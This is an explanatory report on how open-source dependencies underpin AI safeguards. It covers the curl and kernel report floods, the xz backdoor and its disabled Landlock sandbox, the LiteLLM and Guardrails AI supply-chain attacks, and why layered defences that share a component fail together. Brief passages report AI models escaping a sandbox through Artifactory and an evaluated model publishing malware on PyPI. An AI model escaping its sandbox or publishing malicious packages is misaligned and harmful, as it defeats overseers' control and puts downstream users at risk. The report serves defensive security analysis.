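Ingress NGINX, which directs incoming web traffic to the right program on a Kubernetes cluster, had no such rescue. About half of all cloud-native environments relied on it, according to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), yet for years one or two people had maintained it in their free time. In 2024 they announced that they would wind it down and build a replacement. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025), even that announcement attracted too few helpers, so the replacement never became usable.

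The Kubernetes project gave four months' notice and ended all support for ingress nginx in March 2026. Existing copies still run but get no more security fixes, so a company that missed the announcement may notice nothing until someone breaks in. Kubernetes' leaders wrote in January that the design had become impossible to keep secure, even if more people and money arrived. Companies that had to replace it needed spare staff time at short notice, and CNCF's *ingress nginx retirement experience from end users* (2026) lists keeping some staff time in reserve among the lessons.

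No public document links an AI safeguard to Ingress NGINX. UK AISI and METR both test models on Kubernetes, but METR isolates its tests with network rules from Cilium. A company that runs its content filter on Kubernetes could well have used Ingress NGINX to carry requests to the filter, and if so, it has had to find a replacement.

### From false reports to real ones at curl

In 2025, curl's maintainers were struggling with worthless vulnerability reports that people had produced with AI. Stenberg (2026) examines one in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function it named as the cause didn't exist, and it included technical output from a crash that had never happened. Curl paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit reports in the hope of being paid.

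The project ended these rewards at the end of January 2026. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform built for handling them, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) soon called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March but still paid no rewards.

By then the worthless reports had largely stopped, and many more good ones were arriving. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Nearly all showed signs of AI help. According to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), about 15–16% of reports described a genuine vulnerability and roughly another 43% described ordinary bugs.

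More than half of the reports therefore pointed to something worth fixing, and these are harder to deal with than the fakes. Stenberg says that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better ones take longer. Ending the rewards couldn't solve this, because researchers with good AI tools kept sending reports without rewards.

In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was concerned about his hours. The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected. Customers with support contracts kept their access, but no new companies signed up for one.

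The break delayed the next release by two weeks, and anyone who found a flaw in early July had to wait until August to report it. Stenberg knew of no attack that had resulted, but said it was too early to be sure.

In October the team instead brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source code. It was only the third curl vulnerability since 2021 that the team had rated high. The same release fixed 21 less serious ones. A project that ignored AI-assisted reports to protect its maintainers would have missed this flaw.

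Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of its less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them a little more time to exploit a flaw before the fix is out.

Hugging Face's malware scan probably also depends indirectly on curl's library, since ClamAV has used it to download new virus definitions. A flaw in curl's library would be less dangerous than one in libxml2, because the library would normally connect only to ClamAV's servers and not handle the files that strangers upload.

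### The Linux kernel's security list

The kernel matters far more to AI safeguards than curl does. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Willy Tarreau, who helps run the kernel's private security list. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. That rose to perhaps ten a week in 2025 because of worthless AI-written reports. In early 2026, the list received between five and ten reports a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

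Maintainers had also begun to receive duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which Tarreau had never seen before. In May, Linus Torvalds complained that maintainers were spending their time sorting these duplicates and telling people about fixes made weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *linus torvalds says ai bug reports have made the linux security mailing* reports that the kernel's rules now treat a bug found with AI as already public. The finder has to send it directly to the developers responsible, with a tested way to reproduce it.

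Torvalds argues that secrecy achieves little because other people with the same tools will find the same bug. He is probably right about bugs that an AI model finds easily. But a company that uses the Linux kernel to confine its agents can no longer assume that a fix will exist by the time a flaw becomes public.

The number of fixes is also growing. Linux releases used to fix around 500 CVEs each, but by September 2026 the figure was approaching 2,000, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Most of the additional CVEs are minor, often in old or obscure drivers. *AI is finding so many Linux bugs that Canonical is changing how* (Fagioli, 2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is changing its kernel release schedule so that security fixes reach users sooner.

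In his October talk, Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects with the same overload. One is Python, whose developers maintain the pickletools module that Hugging Face uses to inspect model files. Bubblewrap isn't on the list, but perhaps only because few people have used their tools on it yet. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) found that low-quality AI reports were reaching the most popular projects first, and that maintainers of smaller projects, who have fewer people to share the work, feared they would be next.

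### Can AI do some of the work?

AI tools also help maintainers. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, three AI code scanners led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use AI to help check the changes people send them, mostly to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. The kernel's developers have an AI review tool, Sashiko, which began at Google and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026).

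The tools are weaker at judging whether a bug is a security problem. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May, the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's team agreed with one. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong, because its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described.

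This leaves maintainers with most of the work. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have cost $128,000 in staff time before anyone fixed anything. Contrast has a product to sell, and many projects would get far fewer findings, but curl's experience also suggests that findings take much more effort to review than to generate.

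One remedy is for whoever finds a bug to check it before reporting it. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. The kernel's security team now asks people to send a first attempt at a fix with each report. Kroah-Hartman warns that even the best models are wrong about a quarter of the time, so a maintainer has to read these fixes carefully too.

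AI-written fixes have nevertheless become a large part of kernel development. In November 2026, Torvalds said they accounted for most of the progress in the latest version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs such as seccomp's filters, they outnumbered the bug reports. Curl has less to gain from them, because its maintainers usually write a fix quickly once they have decided a report is right, and most of the OSS Scanner's suggested patches needed further human work.

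The kernel team has also found money for a full-time developer to help with its security list. AI companies and other technology firms put up $12.5 million in March for open-source security, though Kroah-Hartman said in the Linux Foundation (2026) announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. Stenberg expects the surge in reports to slow eventually, since most of the flaws are old and each fix leaves fewer to find. Kroah-Hartman told his audience in August to expect a rough 18 months.

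## Could a supply-chain attack reach an AI safeguard?

Yes, and it has already happened. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the AI gateway that some companies use to run their filters and logs, and of Guardrails AI, a library for checking the inputs and outputs of AI applications. Both attacks stole credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens), but nobody has shown that either disabled a safeguard. An earlier and much slower attack, on the compression library xz, better shows how someone might do that.

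### Two years of useful work on xz

Linux distributions use xz to compress the software they ship. Lasse Collin had maintained it for well over a decade as what he called an "unpaid hobby project". In October 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him a small first change. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs events from public emails and code changes, finds that Jia Tan's early contributions seem fine even in retrospect.

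In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's changes was taking too long. Collin had already accepted four of Tan's other changes. Another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked in May whether a related version of xz still had a maintainer. In June, Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do. Kumar kept pressing for a new maintainer, while Ens expressed sympathy and then suggested that Collin hand over part of the project.

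The complaints worked, and by the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. The complaining users were probably invented by whoever was behind Jia Tan.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code to xz directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time. That month, Jia Tan also set Google's free testing service for open-source projects to send its bug reports on xz to Jia Tan. In July, Jia Tan turned off part of this testing for a feature that the backdoor would later rely on. According to the timeline, that change may have been innocent. Each step looked like something a diligent maintainer might do, which is partly why such an attack is hard to spot.

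### Malicious code in the release files

In February 2024, Jia Tan hid the malicious code in files that looked like test data. A compression library needs to be tested on damaged and oddly built files. The project had long documented that many of its test files were handmade and had no readable source, so reviewers had little reason to examine a few more.

These files did nothing on their own. An altered build script extracted the malicious code from them and inserted it into the library. Jia Tan left that script out of the public repository, where people read and discuss the code, and put it only in the release file, the archive that a maintainer prepares for others to build from. Release files often contain extra build scripts, so this one didn't look suspicious.

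Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that the script acted only on certain Linux systems, and only when someone was building a Debian or Red Hat package. He thought the second condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A developer who compiled xz straight from the repository got a library without the backdoor.

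### Why a compression library could affect remote login

The target was the remote login program OpenSSH, which doesn't use xz itself. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions modify OpenSSH to notify systemd, the software that starts and supervises a Linux machine's services, when it is ready. This modification connects OpenSSH to a systemd library that used xz.

When Linux starts a program, it loads the program's libraries into the same memory, along with any libraries that those need. All of this code runs with the program's privileges, and a compression library isn't isolated from the code that checks logins. The backdoor ran while OpenSSH was starting and replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to verify login keys. An attacker who sent the right hidden message could then run any command on the machine without logging in.

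Arch Linux didn't modify OpenSSH in this way, so the backdoor couldn't reach it there. The distributions that did modify it had connected OpenSSH to xz by adding a convenience. The developers of OpenSSH and xz hadn't arranged that connection.

An unrelated change to systemd nearly closed this route. On 29 February, five days after the first poisoned release, a developer proposed that the systemd library stop loading xz automatically, as part of a general effort to trim its dependencies. The change would apparently have defeated the attack, and the systemd developers accepted it on 5 March. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, suspects that the attacker knew it was coming and hurried.

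### Half a second

Andres Freund, a software engineer, was using a test version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing power. He measured a failed login at about 0.3 seconds with the old version of the xz library and 0.8 seconds with the new one. A tool for finding memory errors had also reported problems in xz. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then discovered that the malicious code came from xz itself.

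Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and publicly the next day. By then it had been in the release files for nearly five weeks. It had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions, including Debian's testing branch and a Fedora beta. Several accounts had just pressed Debian to adopt the newest version, and on 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same. If the backdoor had gone unnoticed for a few more weeks, it could have reached stable releases that many companies run on their servers.

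### The sandbox that xz lost

Jia Tan also sabotaged a sandbox, using a much simpler method. The xz command can confine itself with Landlock, the kernel feature that Codex keeps as a fallback. When someone compiles xz, a build script checks whether the computer supports Landlock by trying to compile a test program. On 28 February, Jia Tan added a typo to that program. The test could no longer compile, so the script always treated Landlock as unavailable and built xz without its sandbox.

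The change lists Collin as the committer, and the timeline suggests that he missed the typo. The purpose of the change is unclear, because the sandbox protected the xz command and the login backdoor used only the library. Jia Tan may have been preparing something else.

The typo didn't stop the build or cause an error, because a missing Landlock is normal on older systems. When software uses a protection only if it is available, an attacker can disable the protection just by breaking the check for it. The same typo would have been just as effective in a tool that confines an AI agent, and a user would have found out only by trying something that the sandbox should have blocked.

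### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free tool made by Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version, often in an environment that also contains the credentials for publishing that version.

| Date and time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers steal an access token from Trivy's automated build system |
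| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses the theft and replaces its credentials, but misses some |
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attackers start substituting malicious code for Trivy's releases |
| 19 March, about 20:38 | The Trivy team discovers the attack and begins removing the malicious code |
| 24 March, 10:39 | The attackers publish LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on PyPI |
| 24 March, 10:52 | The attackers publish version 1.82.8 |
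| 24 March, 11:58 | An engineer at the company FutureSearch alerts PyPI |
| 24 March, 12:44 | Hijacked accounts flood the public warning with comments |
| 24 March, between about 13:10 and 13:40 | PyPI blocks further downloads |

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains how the attackers used the access they had kept. Projects usually request a component like Trivy by a version label, and whoever controls the repository can move that label to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on the component that runs Trivy in automated builds, so a company that had been using the same version for years got malicious code. They also copied the names, dates and descriptions from the original changes to make the history look normal.

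The malicious code searched the build environment for credentials and sent them to the attackers, who call themselves TeamPCP. The genuine scan then ran, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua's paid products were not affected, partly because the company reviews open-source releases before adopting them, so its paid products lag behind those releases.

According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the attackers used the stolen credentials to reach one project after another. They infected dozens of npm packages with a worm, a self-spreading program, which stole publishing credentials and used them to infect any other packages those credentials gave access to. On 23 March the attackers reached tools from Checkmarx, another security company, and a day later they reached LiteLLM.

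*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff (2026), lists what went wrong on LiteLLM's side. The company hadn't pinned the security scanner Trivy to one version, so its build system installed whatever version was current. Its publishing credentials were long-lived and stored where any build step could read them, and every step ran in the same environment. As a result, the security scan had access to credentials it didn't need.

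The attackers may have held these credentials for several days. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that LiteLLM installed Trivy as an ordinary Linux package, and Aqua says it had removed the malicious release by the night of 19 March. If both are right, the attackers probably stole the credentials that evening. Replacing them at any time in the next four days would have prevented the attack.

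### How a crash gave it away

The two poisoned versions carried much the same malware. In 1.82.7, it ran when someone started the gateway, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, including the program installing LiteLLM.

This second method had a bug. The malware started a new Python process to do its work, that process triggered the malware again, and the cycle repeated. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes minute by minute how this affected one engineer, Callum McMahon. His code editor launched an old plugin that needed LiteLLM and downloaded version 1.82.8 six minutes after the attackers published it. His laptop became very slow, with about 11,000 processes running, and he forced it to restart.

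McMahon asked Claude Code to investigate. It first told him that the suspicious commands were not malware but probably its own normal activity, and it kept to this explanation after he gave it more evidence. He didn't believe it and asked it to keep looking, and it found the malicious file about half an hour after the restart. McMahon then had it download a fresh copy from PyPI in a container, confirmed that the malware was still there and wrote to PyPI's security team. Claude Code made the search much faster for someone with no training in security research, but a more trusting user might have accepted its first answer.

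The attackers tried to hide a warning that someone had posted as a public bug report on LiteLLM's page. They used 73 hijacked accounts to post 88 comments on the report within 102 seconds. Most of these accounts had already been used to post a similar flood of comments about Trivy. The attackers then used a LiteLLM founder's account to close the report as "not planned". By then the news had spread to other forums, and users opened a second report.

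### How long it lasted and how many people downloaded it

Published estimates of how long the malicious versions were available differ by a factor of about four. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads in that time, and Snyk gives about three hours. The two shorter estimates are almost certainly too low, because McMahon could still download the malware 79 minutes after the first version appeared.

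The best figures come from the registry. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the exposure lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes and people downloaded the poisoned versions more than 119,000 times. Thirteen users reported the package, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which matches the time of McMahon's email.

The download count shows how quickly a poisoned version spreads, but not every download produced a victim, since automated systems may fetch the same package many times and 1.82.7 did nothing unless someone started the gateway. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were taking the newest version automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a poisoned version. Many developers could therefore have installed one without knowing that they used LiteLLM.

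### What the attackers did with it

The best-known victim is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. A different hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*.

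Some of that data may describe how the leading AI companies train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. The breach also led to a class action affecting more than 40,000 people.

No published analysis of the malware describes it disabling a content filter, changing a verdict or deleting a gateway's logs. The malware collected credentials, encrypted them and sent them away. It then tried to spread through any Kubernetes cluster it could reach and to install a hidden program that checked for further instructions every five minutes. When Snyk looked, the address for those instructions returned only links to YouTube videos.

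In both versions, the attackers had put malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway, the program that calls the filters and records the results. That code could have let selected messages through and left them out of the log. The hidden program could also download and run anything the attackers chose, so a machine remained at risk if its owner removed the compromised LiteLLM but not the hidden program.

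Stolen credentials can also weaken a safeguard without altering it. A gateway holds the keys to a company's paid accounts with several model providers. Someone with those keys can send requests directly to the providers, bypassing the company's own filters and logs. The providers' safeguards would still apply.

Companies that ran LiteLLM's gateway from its official container image were not affected, because that image uses pinned versions. But a bank that used the gateway to screen its chatbot's messages might have had every key on the server stolen if it had installed the latest version from PyPI that morning.

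### The attack on Guardrails AI

NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI on PyPI on 11 May 2026. The library's main purpose is to check AI inputs and outputs. Researchers identified the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI blocked it. The project's maintainers saw no sign that it had contacted their servers.

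TeamPCP was responsible again, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public list of malicious packages. This version stole credentials, used them to infect other packages and tried to remain on the machine. Guardrails AI seems to have been just one more package for it to spread through. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) lists the Guardrails AI package in the same wave as the official library of the AI company Mistral and various web development tools.

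That wave also reached two OpenAI employees. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from code repositories the two could access, and nothing else. Attackers can use a poisoned package to steal credentials within hours, even from a company with a large security team.

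### Patience, speed and luck

Whoever was behind the name Jia Tan spent more than two years getting a backdoor into xz, and it was discovered before it reached most of its likely targets. TeamPCP went from poisoning Trivy's releases to poisoning LiteLLM's in five days, and was willing to be caught within hours. A few hours can be enough for a thief, because stolen credentials keep working until someone replaces them.

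A patient attack is better suited to subverting a safeguard than a quick one. A weakened sandbox is useful to an attacker only while people keep trusting it, so the change has to survive reviews, tests and new releases. An attacker with a maintainer's authority can do much to help it survive, as Jia Tan did by taking over the bug reports. TeamPCP had only stolen credentials, and its uploads had no matching release on LiteLLM's public code page, which gave investigators an early clue.

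Luck helped to expose both attacks. Freund happened to investigate a half-second delay that most people would have ignored, and the attacker might have avoided the delay by writing more efficient code. McMahon noticed the LiteLLM malware only because its authors made a mistake. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that the malware would otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

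That is probably true, but "much longer" may have meant hours, not weeks. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP poisoned Telnyx, a library for telephone services. There are no reports of this malware crashing anyone's computer, yet PyPI received its first report of it after 1 hour and 45 minutes. Reports from people PyPI trusts then triggered an automatic block, 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload. Researchers were watching for TeamPCP that week, which must have helped, but in May they also caught the malicious version of Guardrails AI within about two hours.

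The security community now finds crude malware in popular packages fairly reliably, and a company that waits a few days before installing new versions will avoid most of it. There is no similar evidence that detection and waiting work against an attack like the one on xz. That backdoor was available for almost five weeks, and the project's own maintainer was among the people who asked distributions to adopt it.

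An AI model has also used the quick approach during a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

### Which safeguards could go the way of xz?

The xz project was a good target because one tired volunteer maintained it, a great deal of other software relied on it, and unreadable files didn't look out of place in it. Few of the people who depended on it had any reason to examine it closely.

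Among the software behind AI safeguards, libxml2 is probably the closest match to xz. Two new developers took it over in late 2025, after its long-serving maintainer left. Nothing suggests that they have bad intentions, and without them the library would have had no maintainer. But users can't tell an honest newcomer from a patient attacker by the quality of their early work, as Collin's experience with xz showed. A backdoor in libxml2 could run inside ClamAV, the malware scanner that Hugging Face uses, much as xz's code ran inside OpenSSH.

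Bubblewrap has some of the same features. Its funding is unclear, and both Claude Code and Codex rely on it. A malicious change could do more direct damage than in xz, since bubblewrap sets up the restrictions. But a backdoor would be harder to hide, because bubblewrap is small and has little need for opaque test files. The risk depends largely on how many people have to approve a release, and on whether distributions build from the public repository or from an archive that one person prepared.

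An attacker might also target a less obvious dependency, such as the search tool ripgrep. If a tampered copy skipped some of the files that Codex is supposed to hide from the agent, Codex would build the sandbox as usual and leave those files readable. Like xz, ripgrep has no security role of its own, so someone auditing the sandbox could easily overlook it.

Picklescan had a single founder too, but an attacker would now also have to get past reviewers at Hugging Face and Microsoft.

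The kernel is less comparable to xz because, although Landlock has one main maintainer, Mickaël Salaün, other kernel developers can review his changes before a release. Even so, the kernel was within Jia Tan's reach. On 20 March 2024, Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as maintainers of the xz code inside the kernel. The timeline finds no bad intent on Collin's part, but notes that the listing would have given the attacker a useful foothold. Freund discovered the attack eight days later.

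Gaining a maintainer's trust is least likely to work against software that large companies maintain with their own staff, such as Seatbelt, gVisor and Firecracker. A stranger can't become a co-maintainer of Seatbelt by sending Apple good patches and having friends complain about delays. An attacker would need a job at the company or an employee's account. But the LiteLLM attackers got in through badly protected credentials at two companies, Aqua Security and BerriAI, without relying on an exhausted volunteer. Safeguards distributed through a package registry, such as picklescan on PyPI and the optional part of Claude Code's sandbox on npm, face this risk whoever maintains them.

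A hole in an agent's sandbox would also reward an attacker less directly than the xz backdoor, which would have given its owner control of other people's servers. The hole is useless until a program inside the sandbox uses it, so the attacker would still need to get a malicious package or a hidden instruction to the agent. That makes a sandbox less attractive to thieves like TeamPCP than a gateway that holds many keys. The extra step is less of an obstacle when the program inside is already looking for a way out, as OpenAI's models were when they broke out through Artifactory.

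## Do several layers of protection help if they share a dependency?

Several layers of protection help when one of them has a flaw, but they can't protect against the failure of something they all need. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several protections fail at once because they share a component or a weakness. After its models escaped through Artifactory, OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent to avoid such failures.

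### The arithmetic of a shared component

Suppose an AI company protects itself against a misbehaving agent with a sandbox, a filter that checks the agent's commands, and a log collector that alerts staff to suspicious activity. Suppose also that each layer misses a given attack 1% of the time. The figures in this example are illustrative.

If the layers fail independently, one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. If each of n layers fails with probability p, they all fail with probability pⁿ. For three layers at 1%, that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

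Now suppose all three layers run on one machine, and an attack has a 0.1% chance of defeating its kernel. If the kernel fails, every layer fails with it. Otherwise the attack still has to get past each layer separately, with a 1% chance of success at each. If s is the chance that the shared component fails, p the chance that the attack gets past a single layer, and n the number of layers, the attack's total chance of success is s + (1 − s)pⁿ. Here that is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in a thousand. With no shared component it would be one in a million. Sharing the kernel therefore makes the attack about a thousand times more likely to succeed, even though the kernel is ten times less likely to fail than any single layer.

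| Arrangement (illustrative) | Chance that an attack gets past everything |
|---|---|
| Three layers at 1%, nothing shared | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers at 1%, shared kernel at 0.1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Shared kernel, with a fourth layer at 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Shared kernel, with all three layers improved to 0.1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Shared kernel improved to 0.05%, three layers at 1% | About 1 in 2,000 |
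| Shared kernel at 0.1%, but one of the three layers runs elsewhere | About 1 in 91,000 |

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the kernel, so adding a fourth layer or improving the layers gains the company almost nothing. Moving one layer off the kernel helps far more, because an attack that defeats the kernel then still has to get past that layer.

Reliability engineers have an established method for this problem, the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines beta as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from a common cause. If a layer fails 1% of the time and beta is 10%, the common cause makes it fail 0.1% of the time, the same as the kernel's figure above. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states the model's simplifying assumption that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. The nuclear industry led the development of these methods,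 and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the industry's first guideline to 1975.

A single layer can also have many dependencies, any of which might let an attacker in. If a program uses k packages and each has a probability q of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise that year is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 0.1%, again an illustrative figure, the chance is about 18% for 200 packages and about 10% for 100.

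This formula also assumes that compromises are independent, but attacks on packages tend to come in waves. TeamPCP, for example, used the credentials it stole from one project to reach the next. If compromises cluster like this, a year with at least one is less likely than the formula suggests, but a year with one is likely to have several.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Layers can fail together even if they share no component, because the people who build them may make the same mistakes. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Its advocates expected it to make software much more reliable because they assumed the versions would fail independently.

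Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. All 27 followed the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

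Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures had been independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

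Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved versions from both. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

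The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that assuming independence overstates the benefit of multiple versions, not that the method is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that groups of three versions, deciding by majority vote, failed 19 times less often on average than single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

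AI programmers also make the same mistakes as one another. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five coding agents, which used a total of 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the programs they wrote, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had used the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

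Majority voting among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor version accounted for more than half of the single-version average, so outvoting it probably produced much of the gain.

### Why different filters miss the same attacks

A mathematical model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review in *Modelling software design diversity*, explains why developing safeguards separately isn't enough to make them fail independently. Suppose two separately developed content filters each miss 1% of harmful messages. If every message is equally hard to judge, both filters miss 0.01% of them. But suppose instead that both filters catch the easiest 98% of messages and each misses half of the remaining 2%. Each filter still misses 1% overall, but both now miss 0.5%, or 50 times as many.

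In general, the chance that two such filters both fail is the square of their average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between messages. The two failures are independent only if every message is equally hard.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar pattern in checks on the actions that AI agents propose. The checks were a set of pattern-matching rules and several AI models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of those actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. Only 1.3% got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies helped little.

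The rules work differently from the judges, which probably explains why their errors overlapped less. But the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a set of cases about cloud systems and other areas they did not target. Yang also used a fixed set of actions, whereas a real attacker would look for actions that every layer misses.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) points out that the two attack detectors that perform best alone aren't necessarily the best pair, because a weaker one may catch more of what the other misses. For example, in Yang's results, an extra set of rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

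Independence is also hard to confirm by testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. By the same reasoning, confirming a rate of one in a million would take about 4.6 million tests. A company that gets one in a million by multiplying the failure rates of its layers is assuming that the layers fail independently, which it has probably never checked.

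### A sandbox, a filter and a log collector on one machine

Suppose the company runs its agent in a container and puts the filter and log collector on the same host. If a program in the container exploits a kernel flaw and gains full control of the host, it can also stop the filter and alter the logs. New kernel flaws are discovered so often that the company can't dismiss this as unlikely.

Moving the log collector to another machine protects the records it has already received. The US standards agency NIST recommends this in a security control reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. An attacker who controls the original machine can still stop sending records or send false ones, but staff may notice a sudden gap. The second machine probably runs Linux too and may have the same kernel flaw, but the attacker first has to find a way to run code there.

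Safeguards that run on separate machines still share a weakness if one cloud account controls all the machines. With a stolen administrator key, an attacker could loosen the sandbox's network rules, switch off the filter and delete the logs without exploiting a flaw in any of them. A failure at the cloud provider could stop all three safeguards at once.

Different threats require different kinds of separation. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. Placing the servers far apart protects against fires and floods, and giving each a different password makes an attacker guess 13 passwords. Neither measure protects against a back door in software that all 13 servers run.

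The shared component can also be a program, such as LiteLLM's gateway. Moving the log store to another cloud account wouldn't help if a compromised gateway never sent it the record.

### One good component or several different ones?

Using a different component for each layer doesn't always make a system safer, because the replacements may be less reliable. Suppose a company avoids a shared kernel by using three obscure isolation tools, and each layer then fails in 10% of attacks instead of 1%. Even if the layers fail independently, all three fail together once in a thousand attacks, which is no better than sharing the well-tested kernel. At Anthropic, standard isolation tools held up while the company's own additions broke, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

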